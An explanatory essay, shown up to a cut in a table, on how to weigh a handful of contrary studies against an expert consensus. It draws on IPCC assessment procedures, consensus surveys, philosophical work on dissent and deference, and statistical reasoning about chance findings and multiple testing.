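# How much a few contrary studies should count against an expert consensus

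## What is an expert consensus, and what counts as a study against it?

A scientific assessment is a formal review in which a team of experts reads the published research on a question, weighs it, and states how sure they are of the answer. The best-known assessments of climate science come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body with 195 member governments that two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. Individual papers sometimes contradict an assessment's conclusions. Suppose a reader knows the IPCC has concluded that people are responsible for recent global warming, and someone sends her five peer-reviewed papers that attribute it to the sun or the oceans instead. Whether the papers should change her mind depends partly on whether the assessors had already read them, and partly on how often such papers appear even when the assessors are right.

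Expert consensus means agreement among the large majority of researchers qualified to judge a claim. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, uses "unanimity" for agreement among all of them, and argues that requiring it would rule out apparently legitimate cases of consensus, such as the reported 97% agreement on human-caused warming. A 51 to 49 split is too close to be a consensus, but Dellsén doubts that any single number marks the line. Since a consensus can coexist with dissenters, a contrary paper does not refute the statement that experts agree, though it may be evidence that the experts are wrong. Dellsén also describes a kind of consensus in which most experts give a claim roughly the same probability, whether high or low. This is useful for reading IPCC reports, because IPCC authors quite often agree that a question is open.

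### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC's latest completed assessment, its sixth, has a volume from each of three working groups. Papers about the causes of warming bear on the physical-science volume, which Working Group I finished in August 2021. According to the IPCC, 234 experts from 64 countries worked on it: 198 lead authors of various ranks and 36 review editors, who check that the authors properly consider reviewers' comments. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and an elected bureau chooses among them. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, the bureau should aim for a range of scientific views.

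IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature and send it to outside experts. They revise it and send a second draft to experts and governments, and governments then comment once more on the Summary for Policymakers. For the 2021 volume, an IPCC infographic lists 14,000 publications, 1,891 individual reviewers, 47 governments, and three rounds of review that drew 23,462, 51,387 and 3,158 comments. Under its procedures, the IPCC afterwards posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website. Readers can therefore check whether anyone raised a particular contrary paper during review, and may find the authors' reason for setting it aside.

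Governments approve the summary line by line, with authors in the room to check that each change fits the underlying report. They accept the chapters as a whole, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet, and any later substantive change must be for consistency with the summary and appear in a written list. *Governmental Approval*, a study that draws on its author's observation of plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes the line-by-line stage as partly multilateral diplomacy, especially where a sentence touches the UN climate negotiations. That is a fair reason to read the chapter as well as the summary when a claim is in dispute, but not much of a reason to think that governments invented the science, since the authors had written some 2,500 pages, and outside experts had reviewed them, before the session began.

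Contrary papers go into this process along with all the others. The procedures require lead authors to record valid views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view" and review editors to ensure that the text reflects genuine controversies. So if five contrary papers predate an assessment, its authors probably reached their conclusion after weighing them. A reader who starts from the assessment and then lowers her confidence because of those papers is counting them twice. The authors may have considered a paper even if they didn't cite it. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* points out that the literature is too large for authors to cite everything they assess.

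This argument fails for recent papers. The 2021 volume covers only work that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021. The IPCC has therefore not assessed a paper from 2023, and its procedure for correcting errors excludes knowledge that became available after the cut-off. Such a paper has to wait for the seventh assessment. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first physical-science draft for 10 August to 2 October 2026, but governments had not agreed a timetable for publication by 4 December, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options, all of which would put publication of the volume in April or May 2028.

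Authors can also read a contrary paper and weigh it badly. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn in the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that new estimates can stay too close to old ones. As one remedy, they suggest that each author write down a private judgement before the discussion starts.

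### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

IPCC authors have two vocabularies for stating how sure they are. Confidence is a judgement on five levels, from very low to very high. To reach it the authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat the result as a probability. Likelihood terms do stand for probabilities:

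| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

For a quantity such as a temperature change, a "likely range" has a 66% chance of containing the true value and a "very likely range" a 90% chance. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may simply state a finding as fact.

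The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods* explains that when authors assign "low confidence" to a conclusion, they are offering the best one that current knowledge allows and expect that it may change. It does not mean that they are confident of the opposite. The same chapter cites a survey with 10,792 responses from 24 countries, in which lay readers took high-likelihood statements as less probable than the authors intended and low-likelihood statements as more probable. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism from specialists that fifth-assessment authors applied the scheme inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

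An IPCC author who calls a finding "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that it is false. If IPCC authors judge their own certainty well, some of their "likely" findings will turn out to be wrong, and contrary papers on those findings will be correct.

### Which claim does the study dispute?

A paper can contradict the IPCC on a core claim, a magnitude or a side claim, which have very different standing. The summary of *Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) contains an example of each.

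The core claim is that people are warming the climate, which the summary calls "unequivocal". Its best estimate of human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 is 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. The measured rise is 1.06°C. The summary puts the contribution of natural drivers such as the sun and volcanoes between −0.1°C and +0.1°C, and that of the climate's internal variability between −0.2°C and +0.2°C. A paper that attributes the warming to natural causes therefore has to show that they produced about 1°C, when the summary attributes almost none to them. It also has to explain why greenhouse gases did not produce the warming that physics predicts, and why the observed pattern fits them so well, with nights warming faster than days and the stratosphere cooling while the air below it warmed.

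Climate sensitivity is the amount of eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, which is narrower than the range in the previous assessment. If a new paper estimated 2.2°C, its result would fall outside the likely range but inside the very likely one, so the assessors would already have allowed for the possibility that it was right. More importantly, the paper would accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet and dispute only how much. Only an estimate close to zero would threaten that core claim.

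The summary's claims about tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, are side claims. It reports low confidence in any long-term trend in how many form, but rates it likely that the share of major storms (Categories 3 to 5) has grown over the past four decades. A paper that finds no growth in that share would contradict the summary, though only on a claim rated "likely", while a paper that finds no long-term rise in the number of hurricanes would not. Neither paper would have much bearing on whether people are warming the climate, because scientists establish that from temperature records, ocean heat, measurements of radiation and the physics of gases.

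Five contrary papers therefore may not all be evidence against the same claim. If one concerns hurricanes, three concern climate sensitivity and one concerns the cause of warming, only the last challenges the core claim.

### The statistical terms

Many contrary studies rest on a statistical result, and a coin example can explain the terms used to describe such results. Someone suspects that a coin is unfair, tosses it 100 times and gets 61 heads.

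The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested hypothesis and the model's assumptions were true. Suppose a coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses. The hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the model assumes that one toss does not affect the next. A fair coin lands at least this far from 50 heads, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time, so p = 0.035. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. By that threshold, 61 heads is significant and 60 heads, with p = 0.057, is not, although the two results are almost the same evidence.

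Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, an experiment with 100 tosses has a power of only about 46%, so the experimenter will miss the bias more often than not. With 400 tosses, the power is about 98%. A finding of no significant effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tosses the experiment used.

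A confidence interval gives a range for the quantity itself. Sixty-one heads in 100 tosses yields a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 71% for the coin's true rate of heads. The 95% describes the method: if many people repeated the experiment and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. It does not follow that 95% of future results will fall inside this particular interval. The chance is usually much lower, as Scientifically Sound's *Common misinterpretations of statistical tests* (2016) points out, and for repeats of the same size it averages about 83%. Two perfectly good studies can therefore disagree more often than one might expect. (The IPCC's confidence levels have nothing to do with this kind of confidence, despite the shared word.)

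Publication bias occurs when a study's findings affect its chance of being published. If many people test fair coins and journals publish only the statistically significant results, every coin in the journals will appear unfair.

A systematic error comes from the method or the instrument, and collecting more data in the same way does not remove it. Suppose someone recording coin tosses writes down one tail in ten as a head. A fair coin will then appear to land heads about 55% of the time. After a million tosses, the confidence interval will be narrow and the p-value tiny, but the estimate will still be wrong. Neither figure accounts for the error, because both are calculated as if every toss had been recorded correctly.

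Many people read p = 0.05 as a 5% chance that the finding is false. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) corrects this and related mistakes. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the coin is fair, so it can't measure how probable it is that the coin is fair. Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins, of which 100 land heads 60% of the time and 900 are fair. If each coin is tossed 100 times, about 46 of the biased coins and 32 of the fair ones will give a result significant at the 5% level, so about 41% of the significant results will be false alarms. With only 10 biased coins among the 1,000, the figure would be about 88%.

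The share of biased coins in the bag is an example of a prior, the probability of a claim before the new evidence is counted. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A coin that favours heads 60% of the time gives exactly 61 heads in about 8% of experiments, and a fair coin does so in about 0.7%, so the ratio is roughly 11. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If 100 of the 1,000 coins in the bag are biased, the odds that a coin is biased start at 1 to 9 and become 11 to 9, a probability of about 55%. If only one of the 1,000 were biased, the same 61 heads would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 1%.

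## How much is expert agreement worth, and does dissent weaken it?

Most people can't check the physics of global warming for themselves, but they can find out what nearly all the people who study it believe. The classic argument for treating such agreement as evidence is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Imagine a jury answering a yes-or-no question. Each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors make their mistakes independently. Condorcet showed that the majority is then right more often than any single juror, and that its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of a jury of 3 is right about 65% of the time, of 11 about 75%, and of 101 about 98%. (With jurors who are right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98%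 of the time.)

Near-unanimity is far stronger evidence than a bare majority. If each juror is right 60% of the time, each vote for a conclusion multiplies its odds by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each vote against divides them by 1.5. If 97 of 100 such jurors agree, the three dissenting votes cancel three of the others, and the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the power of 94, or about 36 quadrillion to one.

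That number doesn't apply to real experts, because their errors aren't independent. They learn from the same textbooks, read the same journals and often use the same data. Suppose 96 of the 101 jurors copy the majority of the other five. The jury is then right only as often as the majority of those five, about 68% of the time. A shared error is worse, because adding jurors doesn't make it less likely. If there is a 5% chance that a faulty dataset has misled every expert in a field, their majority can't be right more than 95% of the time.

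A glaciologist who changes her mind because a colleague has shown her a flaw in her reasoning has still checked the reasoning. If she changes it because the colleague is famous, her agreement adds no evidence. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, defends thinking for oneself as an ideal for experts, and offers a proof that agreement is more reliable among experts who do. *Value of independence between experts* objects that the proof depends on a hidden assumption about how groups reason. Experts who influence one another agree more often, but probability theory alone can't settle whether the added agreement is on truths or on falsehoods. The paper instead defends independent thinking on the grounds that it brings more critical viewpoints to a claim, which makes errors more likely to be caught. That seems right, and it means that agreement among ten experts with different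 methods is stronger evidence than agreement among ten with the same one.

### How many climate scientists agree?

The most famous count is by Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. They searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and rated 11,944 abstracts. Two people read each abstract without seeing its authors or journal. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming. Of the rest, 97.1% endorsed the view that humans are causing warming, 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% described the cause as uncertain.

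The raters were volunteers for Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism, and they accepted the consensus themselves. They initially disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings. As a check, Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own papers. Only 14% of those invited replied, but they rated 2,142 papers, and 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed the consensus. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) criticises the original paper for not testing for systematic differences between raters and for leaving many abstracts unaccounted for. These criticisms of the method are fair, but the authors' own ratings make it unlikely that the raters invented the result.

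Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise on papers published from 2012 to 2020. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125, discarded 282 that were not about climate science, and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. Their headline figure of 99.85% counts papers with no stated position as part of the consensus. They argue that people who doubted human-caused warming would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of its effects without questioning its cause. That may be true, but a paper on ice-thickness radar is weak evidence of what its authors think about carbon dioxide. When Lynas and colleagues exclude papers with no stated position, as Cook and colleagues did, they get 99.53%, which is the figure to compare with 97.1%.

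Lynas and colleagues also searched specifically for sceptical papers. They scored all 88,125 papers for words common in earlier sceptical abstracts, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and read the 1,000 with the highest scores. They found 28 sceptical papers, many of which attributed warming to cosmic rays, the sun or natural fluctuations. If the random sample is representative, the whole collection contains about 120, although the margin of error is wide because the sample included only four. Either way, someone could easily find five contrary papers to send to a friend.

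A count of abstracts can misstate how many scientists agree, however, because one prolific sceptic can write ten papers, and a scientist who never mentions the cause of warming in an abstract isn't counted at all. When Cook and colleagues counted authors instead of abstracts, the endorsing share rose from 97.1% to 98.4%. Endorsements are also easily mistaken for independent tests. The raters counted an abstract as an implicit endorsement if, for example, it called storing carbon in soil important for mitigating climate change. Researchers who write this accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet but haven't tested it. In Lynas and colleagues' random sample, only 19 abstracts stated outright that humans are the main cause. The 97% therefore measures how widely researchers accept the claim, and far fewer have tested it.

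According to Monash Lens (2021), a 2009 survey found that 80% of Earth scientists, and 97.4% of those actively publishing on climate, agreed that humans were causing warming. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey ten years later and found that about 91% of Earth scientists agreed, as did 98.7% of 153 confirmed climate experts. Agreement was 100% among the experts with 20 or more climate papers in the previous five years.

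Surveys have their own weaknesses, mainly low response rates and narrow samples. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues tried to reduce both by having a colleague at each scientist's institution send a single question. They asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 (34%) replied. The results don't bear on climate, but the researchers argue that such polls can test an exact statement that may not appear in the literature.

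### Can dissent make a consensus stronger evidence?

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that 100% agreement is often no better evidence than 97%, because perfect agreement on a difficult question is suspicious. In the early 1900s the French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. Several other French physicists then reported seeing it too, presumably because of his standing, and the idea became widely accepted in France.

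Dellsén uses "Groupthink" for the hypothesis that, once a majority of experts accepted a theory, virtually all the others adopted it uncritically, whatever the evidence. If that happened, the others' agreement gives an outsider no evidence about whether the theory is true. Groupthink tends to produce unanimity, so unanimity is evidence of groupthink and the presence of a few dissenters is evidence against it.

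To weigh this against the obvious advantage of having more experts on one side, Dellsén starts from an outsider who already knows that most experts accept the theory. Let T be the theory, G groupthink, and E the discovery of exactly how many accept it. The support that E gives to T is the logarithm of this likelihood ratio:

[P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | T, not G) × (1 − P(G))] ÷ [P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | not T, not G) × (1 − P(G))]

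P(E | G) means the probability of E if G is true. The groupthink term is the same in the numerator and the denominator, because experts caught in groupthink would agree whether or not the theory was true. The larger that term is, the closer the ratio gets to 1, where agreement is no evidence either way.

Dellsén illustrates this with 100 experts, at least 51 of whom are known to accept a theory. The outsider gives groupthink a probability of 1%. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. With groupthink, near-unanimity is likely. On these assumptions, the theory has the most support when 95 experts accept it, and acceptance by all 100 supports it about as much as acceptance by 86.

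The 1% matters so much because independent experts who are each right 90% of the time would almost never agree completely. All 49 would accept a true theory only about 0.6% of the time, whereas exactly 44 would do so about 18% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that groupthink produces a 100–0 split 20% of the time and a 95–5 split 3% of the time. The formula then gives a likelihood ratio of about 600 when 95 of 100 experts accept the theory and about 4 when all 100 do.

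Dellsén also derives general conditions. If independent experts would practically never reach wide agreement on a false theory, then consensus beats unanimity exactly when

P(consensus | T, not G) ÷ P(unanimity | T, not G) > P(consensus | G) ÷ P(unanimity | G).

In the example, the left side is about 32 and the right side is 0.15, so consensus wins easily. But the left side depends heavily on how often a good expert would reject a true theory. The table varies only that rate.

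| Chance that an independent expert accepts a true theory | Likelihood ratio if 95 of 100 accept | Likelihood ratio if 100 of 100 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 600 | about 4 |
| 95% | about 200 | about 40 |
| 99% | about 1.4 | about 300 |

Unanimity gains the advantage between 96% and 97%. Dellsén acknowledges the general point and exempts claims on which experts are hardly fallible any more, such as that the Earth is round or that bacteria cause tuberculosis. He doesn't say how to tell when a theory has become one of these claims. This is a problem for his main example, human-caused warming, which may well be one already. IPCC authors call it unequivocal, and agreement has risen to 100% among the most-published experts in the survey by Myers and colleagues. Such agreement would be alarming if it came from groupthink, but expected if the evidence has simply become too strong for specialists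 to miss. Dellsén's formula can't decide between these explanations, because an outsider has to put in her own estimate of how fallible the experts are.

His argument shows that a few dissenters needn't weaken a consensus, but not that each new contrary paper strengthens it. He compares different splits of opinion, and a reader who knows that 97% of experts agree has already counted the other 3%. If she then meets three of them, she learns nothing new about the split, though their papers may contain arguments that deserve an answer.

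The dissent also has to come from people judging the evidence for themselves. Cook and colleagues recount that in 1991 the Western Fuels Association ran a $510,000 campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", with dissenting scientists as its spokesmen. Dellsén thinks that when such campaigns succeed in finding dissenters, the consensus should become more credible, but that depends on how they found them. If the scientists already held those views, their existence is some evidence against groupthink, and the publicity adds nothing. But if a sponsor would have produced five dissenters whatever the state of the field, their presence can't show that the field tolerates dissent. In the example with 100 experts, a 95–5 split with five bought dissenters would be worth about as much as a 100–0 split, so its ratio would be 4 instead of 600. The same goes for people who would oppose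 any majority. Sponsored dissent therefore does little to weaken the consensus or to show that the field tolerates dissent.

Dellsén's other argument, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, is that disagreement about neighbouring questions can strengthen a consensus. People who disagree readily don't reach agreement easily, so the agreement they do reach means more. This is a reply to climate sceptics who say that scientists who can't agree on whether warming paused, or why, shouldn't be trusted on what causes warming. Disagreement on nearby questions makes a consensus more likely to be justified if such disagreement is more common among groups with justified consensuses than among groups with unjustified ones. Suppose an outsider thinks it 90% likely that a consensus is justified, and that disagreement on nearby questions is twice as common when it is. If she learns of such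 disagreement, her odds rise from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, or about 95%.

Dellsén limits the argument to questions in the same field, since physicists' disagreements about God don't show how carefully they judge physics. He also treats it as one reason that others may outweigh. The IPCC's 2021 summary fits the argument well. It gives a wide range for climate sensitivity and has low confidence in trends in the number of hurricanes, so the IPCC's scientists evidently don't agree on everything. A critic could still answer that researchers might argue freely about hurricanes and feel pressure only on the politically charged question of who is to blame, in which case their disagreement about hurricanes would be no reassurance.

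### When is a consensus a sign of knowledge?

Boaz Miller, a philosopher of science, asks in *The social dimensions of scientific knowledge* how to tell, in practice, whether agreement among scientists amounts to shared knowledge. Dellsén summarises the conditions that Miller proposed in earlier work. Several different kinds of evidence should support the theory. The people who agree should apply the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, so that they are agreeing on the same claim. They should also come from different social backgrounds, which makes it less likely that a shared prejudice explains their agreement.

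The historian of science Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on how the theory has fared. Dellsén reports three of her reasons for trusting the climate consensus: repeated attempts to refute the theory have failed, it fits data it wasn't built to fit, and many types of evidence support it. The third is the best protection against the shared-error problem, because faults in a thermometer network can't also have produced the readings of ocean heat or stratospheric cooling.

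Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, argues that experts must be trustworthy as well as knowledgeable. Outsiders need some assurance that experts are open to inquiry, respond to criticism and don't let private interests decide their conclusions. She accepts that experts are more likely to be right than other people, and that their agreement is some evidence that their conclusions are robust, but she warns against equating agreement with certainty.

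Experts can also present more agreement than they have. In 1956 a panel of geneticists convened by the US National Academy of Sciences reported on the dangers of atomic radiation. They agreed publicly on the likely number of mutations, but left out how much they disagreed about the uncertainty and how to calculate it, apparently to protect their authority. Readers of the report would have mistaken a negotiated position for independent agreement. The IPCC's practice of publishing its reviewers' comments offers some protection against this.

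Dellsén points out that all these tests are hard for a layperson to apply. She would have to become an amateur scientist to judge whether lines of evidence are really different, and an amateur sociologist to judge whether a research community is diverse and open. He therefore prefers arguments from the pattern of opinion, which anyone can look up. But to use his formula, she still has to estimate how fallible the experts are and how likely groupthink is, so she can't entirely avoid these judgements.

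### Do funding and careers enforce agreement?

Critics of climate science say that she should put groupthink well above 1%. Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at MIT, argued in *Climate Science: Is It Currently Designed to Answer Questions?* (2008) that governments came to fund the field out of fear, which gave scientists and their institutions an interest in maintaining that fear, and that sceptical papers met unusual obstacles to publication. Critics could add that the people who review grants and hire young researchers mostly hold the majority view. A doubter may therefore keep quiet, change subject or never get a job, and in each case surveys will miss the dissent.

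This argument is serious because that kind of dependence makes agreement less informative. But not all the pressures favor agreement. Economic geologists study deposits of ores and fuels, and many owe their careers to industries that climate policy threatens. Monash Lens reports that 47% of them accepted human-caused warming in the 2009 survey and 84% ten years later. If pay determined opinion, this group should have been among the last to change its mind. Governments can also punish agreement. In Carbon Brief's *Prof Ben Santer*, the climate scientist, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that the first Trump administration cut his group's funding for research on the causes of warming after the group had shown that an official's statement to the US Senate was wrong. That is his interpretation of the cut, and one case is little evidence of how often such things happen.

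Hidden doubters would also have to be very numerous to matter. Suppose that for every scientist who openly rejects the consensus or calls the question uncertain, three more privately share that view but publish as if they agreed. Non-endorsers would rise from 2.9% to about 12%, and the other 88% would still be a large majority.

The critics' argument is stronger if pressure affects which studies scientists carry out, because then even sincere agreement would rest on lopsided evidence, and no survey could detect the problem. The best check is evidence produced without that pressure. In 1896, long before climate policy could affect scientists' careers or funding, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by several degrees. His estimate was crude, but such pressure can't explain why he found substantial warming.

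### Should a layperson defer to the experts?

Even a good consensus is sometimes wrong, and a reader who reads five contrary papers can see arguments that a survey can't show. Philosophers and essayists disagree about whether she should trust her own reading of those arguments.

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues for deferring to experts in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He compares working through the arguments on a disputed public question with adopting the view of most experts. The experts know more, have spent far longer on the question and are usually at least as clever. So if someone who works through the arguments agrees with them, her work has added little, and if she disagrees, she has most likely made a mistake. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* goes further and argues that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking contributes to the spread of conspiracy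 theories and distrust of experts.

Deferring to experts takes judgement too, because someone has to decide who the experts are, what question they have answered and whether they had good reasons. A reader who defers to "scientists" on hurricanes may attribute to them a claim that they hold with low confidence. This is a good reason to use critical thinking to find out what the experts believe, but it doesn't show that she can judge the physics better than they do.

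Gregory Lewis, a British doctor and researcher, defends an even stronger position in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). His central argument, from symmetry, is that a person shouldn't favour an opinion just because it is her own. A stranger choosing between her opinion and those of many others who are at least as well informed would have no reason to favour hers, and she has no reason to either. A common objection is that if everybody deferred, nobody would be left to defer to, since a thousand experts who all copy each other provide no more evidence than one. Lewis answers by separating a person's own impression of the evidence from her final belief. She can report and argue for her impression, so that others can use it, and still base her final belief on the consensus.

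If scientists deferred to the majority as readily as laypeople should, their agreement would lose the independence that makes it valuable. Dellsén thinks this gives scientists a reason to judge for themselves within their own field, even when each would be right more often by conforming. A climatologist may therefore help the public by pursuing an unpopular idea, even if the public is right not to believe it yet.

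Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, argues against general deference in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks the right amount of trust depends on incentives. An outsider should expect obvious errors to be gone where people who find them can profit, as in a stock market, but such errors can last for years where nobody who could fix them gains by doing so. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was doing the country great harm by keeping monetary policy too tight. Its officials didn't suffer personally for this, so he didn't treat their seniority as strong evidence that they were right. The bank later loosened its policy, and he thinks the results supported his view.

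Defenders of modesty can answer that Yudkowsky sided with one group of professional economists against another, which is much easier than outdoing a field whose experts agree. They can also point out that nearly everyone who rejects expert opinion, including people who are badly wrong, blames corrupt incentives, so doing so is poor evidence of being right. Yudkowsky partly accepts this and advises people who trust their own judgement to test it with experiments and bets.

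Deference is the better default for someone without a tested record in the subject, though Yudkowsky is right that it should vary with incentives. A scientist who proved that global warming was natural would face hostile reviewers at first, but would also have made one of the most important discoveries of the century, and some of the richest companies in the world would have a strong incentive to promote it. A mistaken consensus on the cause of warming is therefore much less likely to survive unnoticed than a central bank's poor choice of policy. On a minor question that few people study and nobody profits from correcting, a reader has more reason to take a contrary paper seriously.

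## How many contrary results would chance produce if the consensus were right?

Some contrary papers will exist even if the consensus is right and every researcher is honest and careful. In *Beware The Man Of One Study* (2014), a blog post about medical research, Scott Alexander imagines a weakly effective drug that many groups have tested. In the best case, their results form something like a bell curve around the truth, with a few far out on either side. His rough counts, reproduced in *Studies and Statistics* on the forum LessWrong, are about five studies that find the drug very good, five that wrongly find it harmful, and one that finds it may be dangerous. An opponent of the drug could therefore cite several real papers accurately.

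Alexander made up his counts as an illustration. In simple cases, one can calculate how many contrary results to expect. The number depends on the consensus position and the studies' statistical power.

### If the consensus is that there is no effect

Suppose experts agree that the phase of the moon has no effect on hospital admissions, and they are right. If 200 teams test for an effect on separate data, using the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 5% of them, or 10 teams, will report one by chance. Roughly five will find more admissions at full moon and five will find fewer. The number of teams reporting an effect will usually be between 4 and 16.

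Someone who believes in the lunar effect can now collect the five papers that found more admissions. These papers agree with each other, and they may all be free of mistakes. The best clue that luck produced them is that the other five papers found the opposite. If all 10 significant results were flukes, there would be only about a 1 in 500 chance of them all pointing the same way. So if a complete search finds 10 significant results, all in the same direction, the researchers probably share a bias or the effect is real. But the papers' agreement means very little if an advocate picked them.

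The count can also show that the consensus is wrong. If the consensus were right, chance would produce 30 or more significant results in 200 tests less than once in a million tries. In practice, outsiders rarely know how many tests researchers ran, because researchers may never publish the ones that found nothing.

### If the consensus is that there is an effect

Suppose a drug works, and 100 trials each have 80% power to detect its effect. About 20 will give a non-significant result. A critic could cite all 20 as trials that "failed to find an effect", even though we should expect about that many when a drug works.

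If the consensus were right, chance would very rarely produce a significant result in the wrong direction. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and in a study with 80% power the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. A trial of a beneficial treatment would therefore have to miss the true effect by about 4.8 standard errors to find significant harm, which would happen in about one trial in a million. Only about 0.3% of trials would produce any estimate on the wrong side of zero, significant or not.

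Weak studies are much less reliable. At 10% power, the true effect is only about 0.65 standard errors from zero, so about a quarter of the estimates have the wrong sign, and a few of those are significant. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls a significant result with the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error. The table gives the expected results of 10,000 studies of a real effect if chance is the only source of error.

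| Power | Significant, right direction | Not significant | Significant, wrong direction | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.009% |
| 20% | 1,990 | 8,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 955 | 9,000 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 6% | 480 | 9,400 | 120 | 20% |

Alexander's five trials with the wrong sign are therefore plausible only if the trials were weak or some were badly run. At 80% power it would take about 2,000 trials to get five estimates on the wrong side of zero. (He does allow for differences in quality, which would widen the scatter.)

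Significant results from weak studies also tend to exaggerate the size of effects. *Beyond Power Calculations* calls the factor by which a significant result may overstate an effect the "Type M error" (M for magnitude). At 10% power, an estimate can't reach significance unless it is at least three times the true effect, and significant estimates average about 3.7 times the true effect. At 80% power, the average exaggeration is about 12%. So a weak study can get the direction of an effect right and still contradict an assessment badly on its size.

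*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds the smallest size that matters. That may well be better advice for someone planning a trial, but it doesn't change the arithmetic in the table. Applying the table to a real study does, however, require first guessing the size of the true effect.

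Chance easily explains null results, and it explains some contrary results from weak studies. But it is a very poor explanation for a significant contrary result from a strong study. Unless the consensus is wrong, such a result probably comes from systematic error or from selection among many tests.

If a paper attributes most of global warming to the sun when the IPCC attributes almost none, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the difference. Either the paper's method or the IPCC's is at fault, and a reader has to examine the methods to find out which.

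### What happens when researchers run many tests?

A single paper can contain dozens of tests. Suppose there is no effect anywhere, and researchers run k independent tests with a significance threshold of α. Each test avoids a false alarm with probability 1 − α, so all of them avoid one with probability (1 − α)^k. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^k.

With a threshold of 0.05, this is 23% for 5 tests, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100.

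Statisticians have two common ways of correcting for this. Suppose a team tests whether rainfall has changed in each of 20 regions and finds p-values below 0.05 in six of them.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | False-discovery-rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
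| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 0.0150 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. Only the first region passes. The correction also reduces power, so a test with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold has only about 41% at 0.0025.

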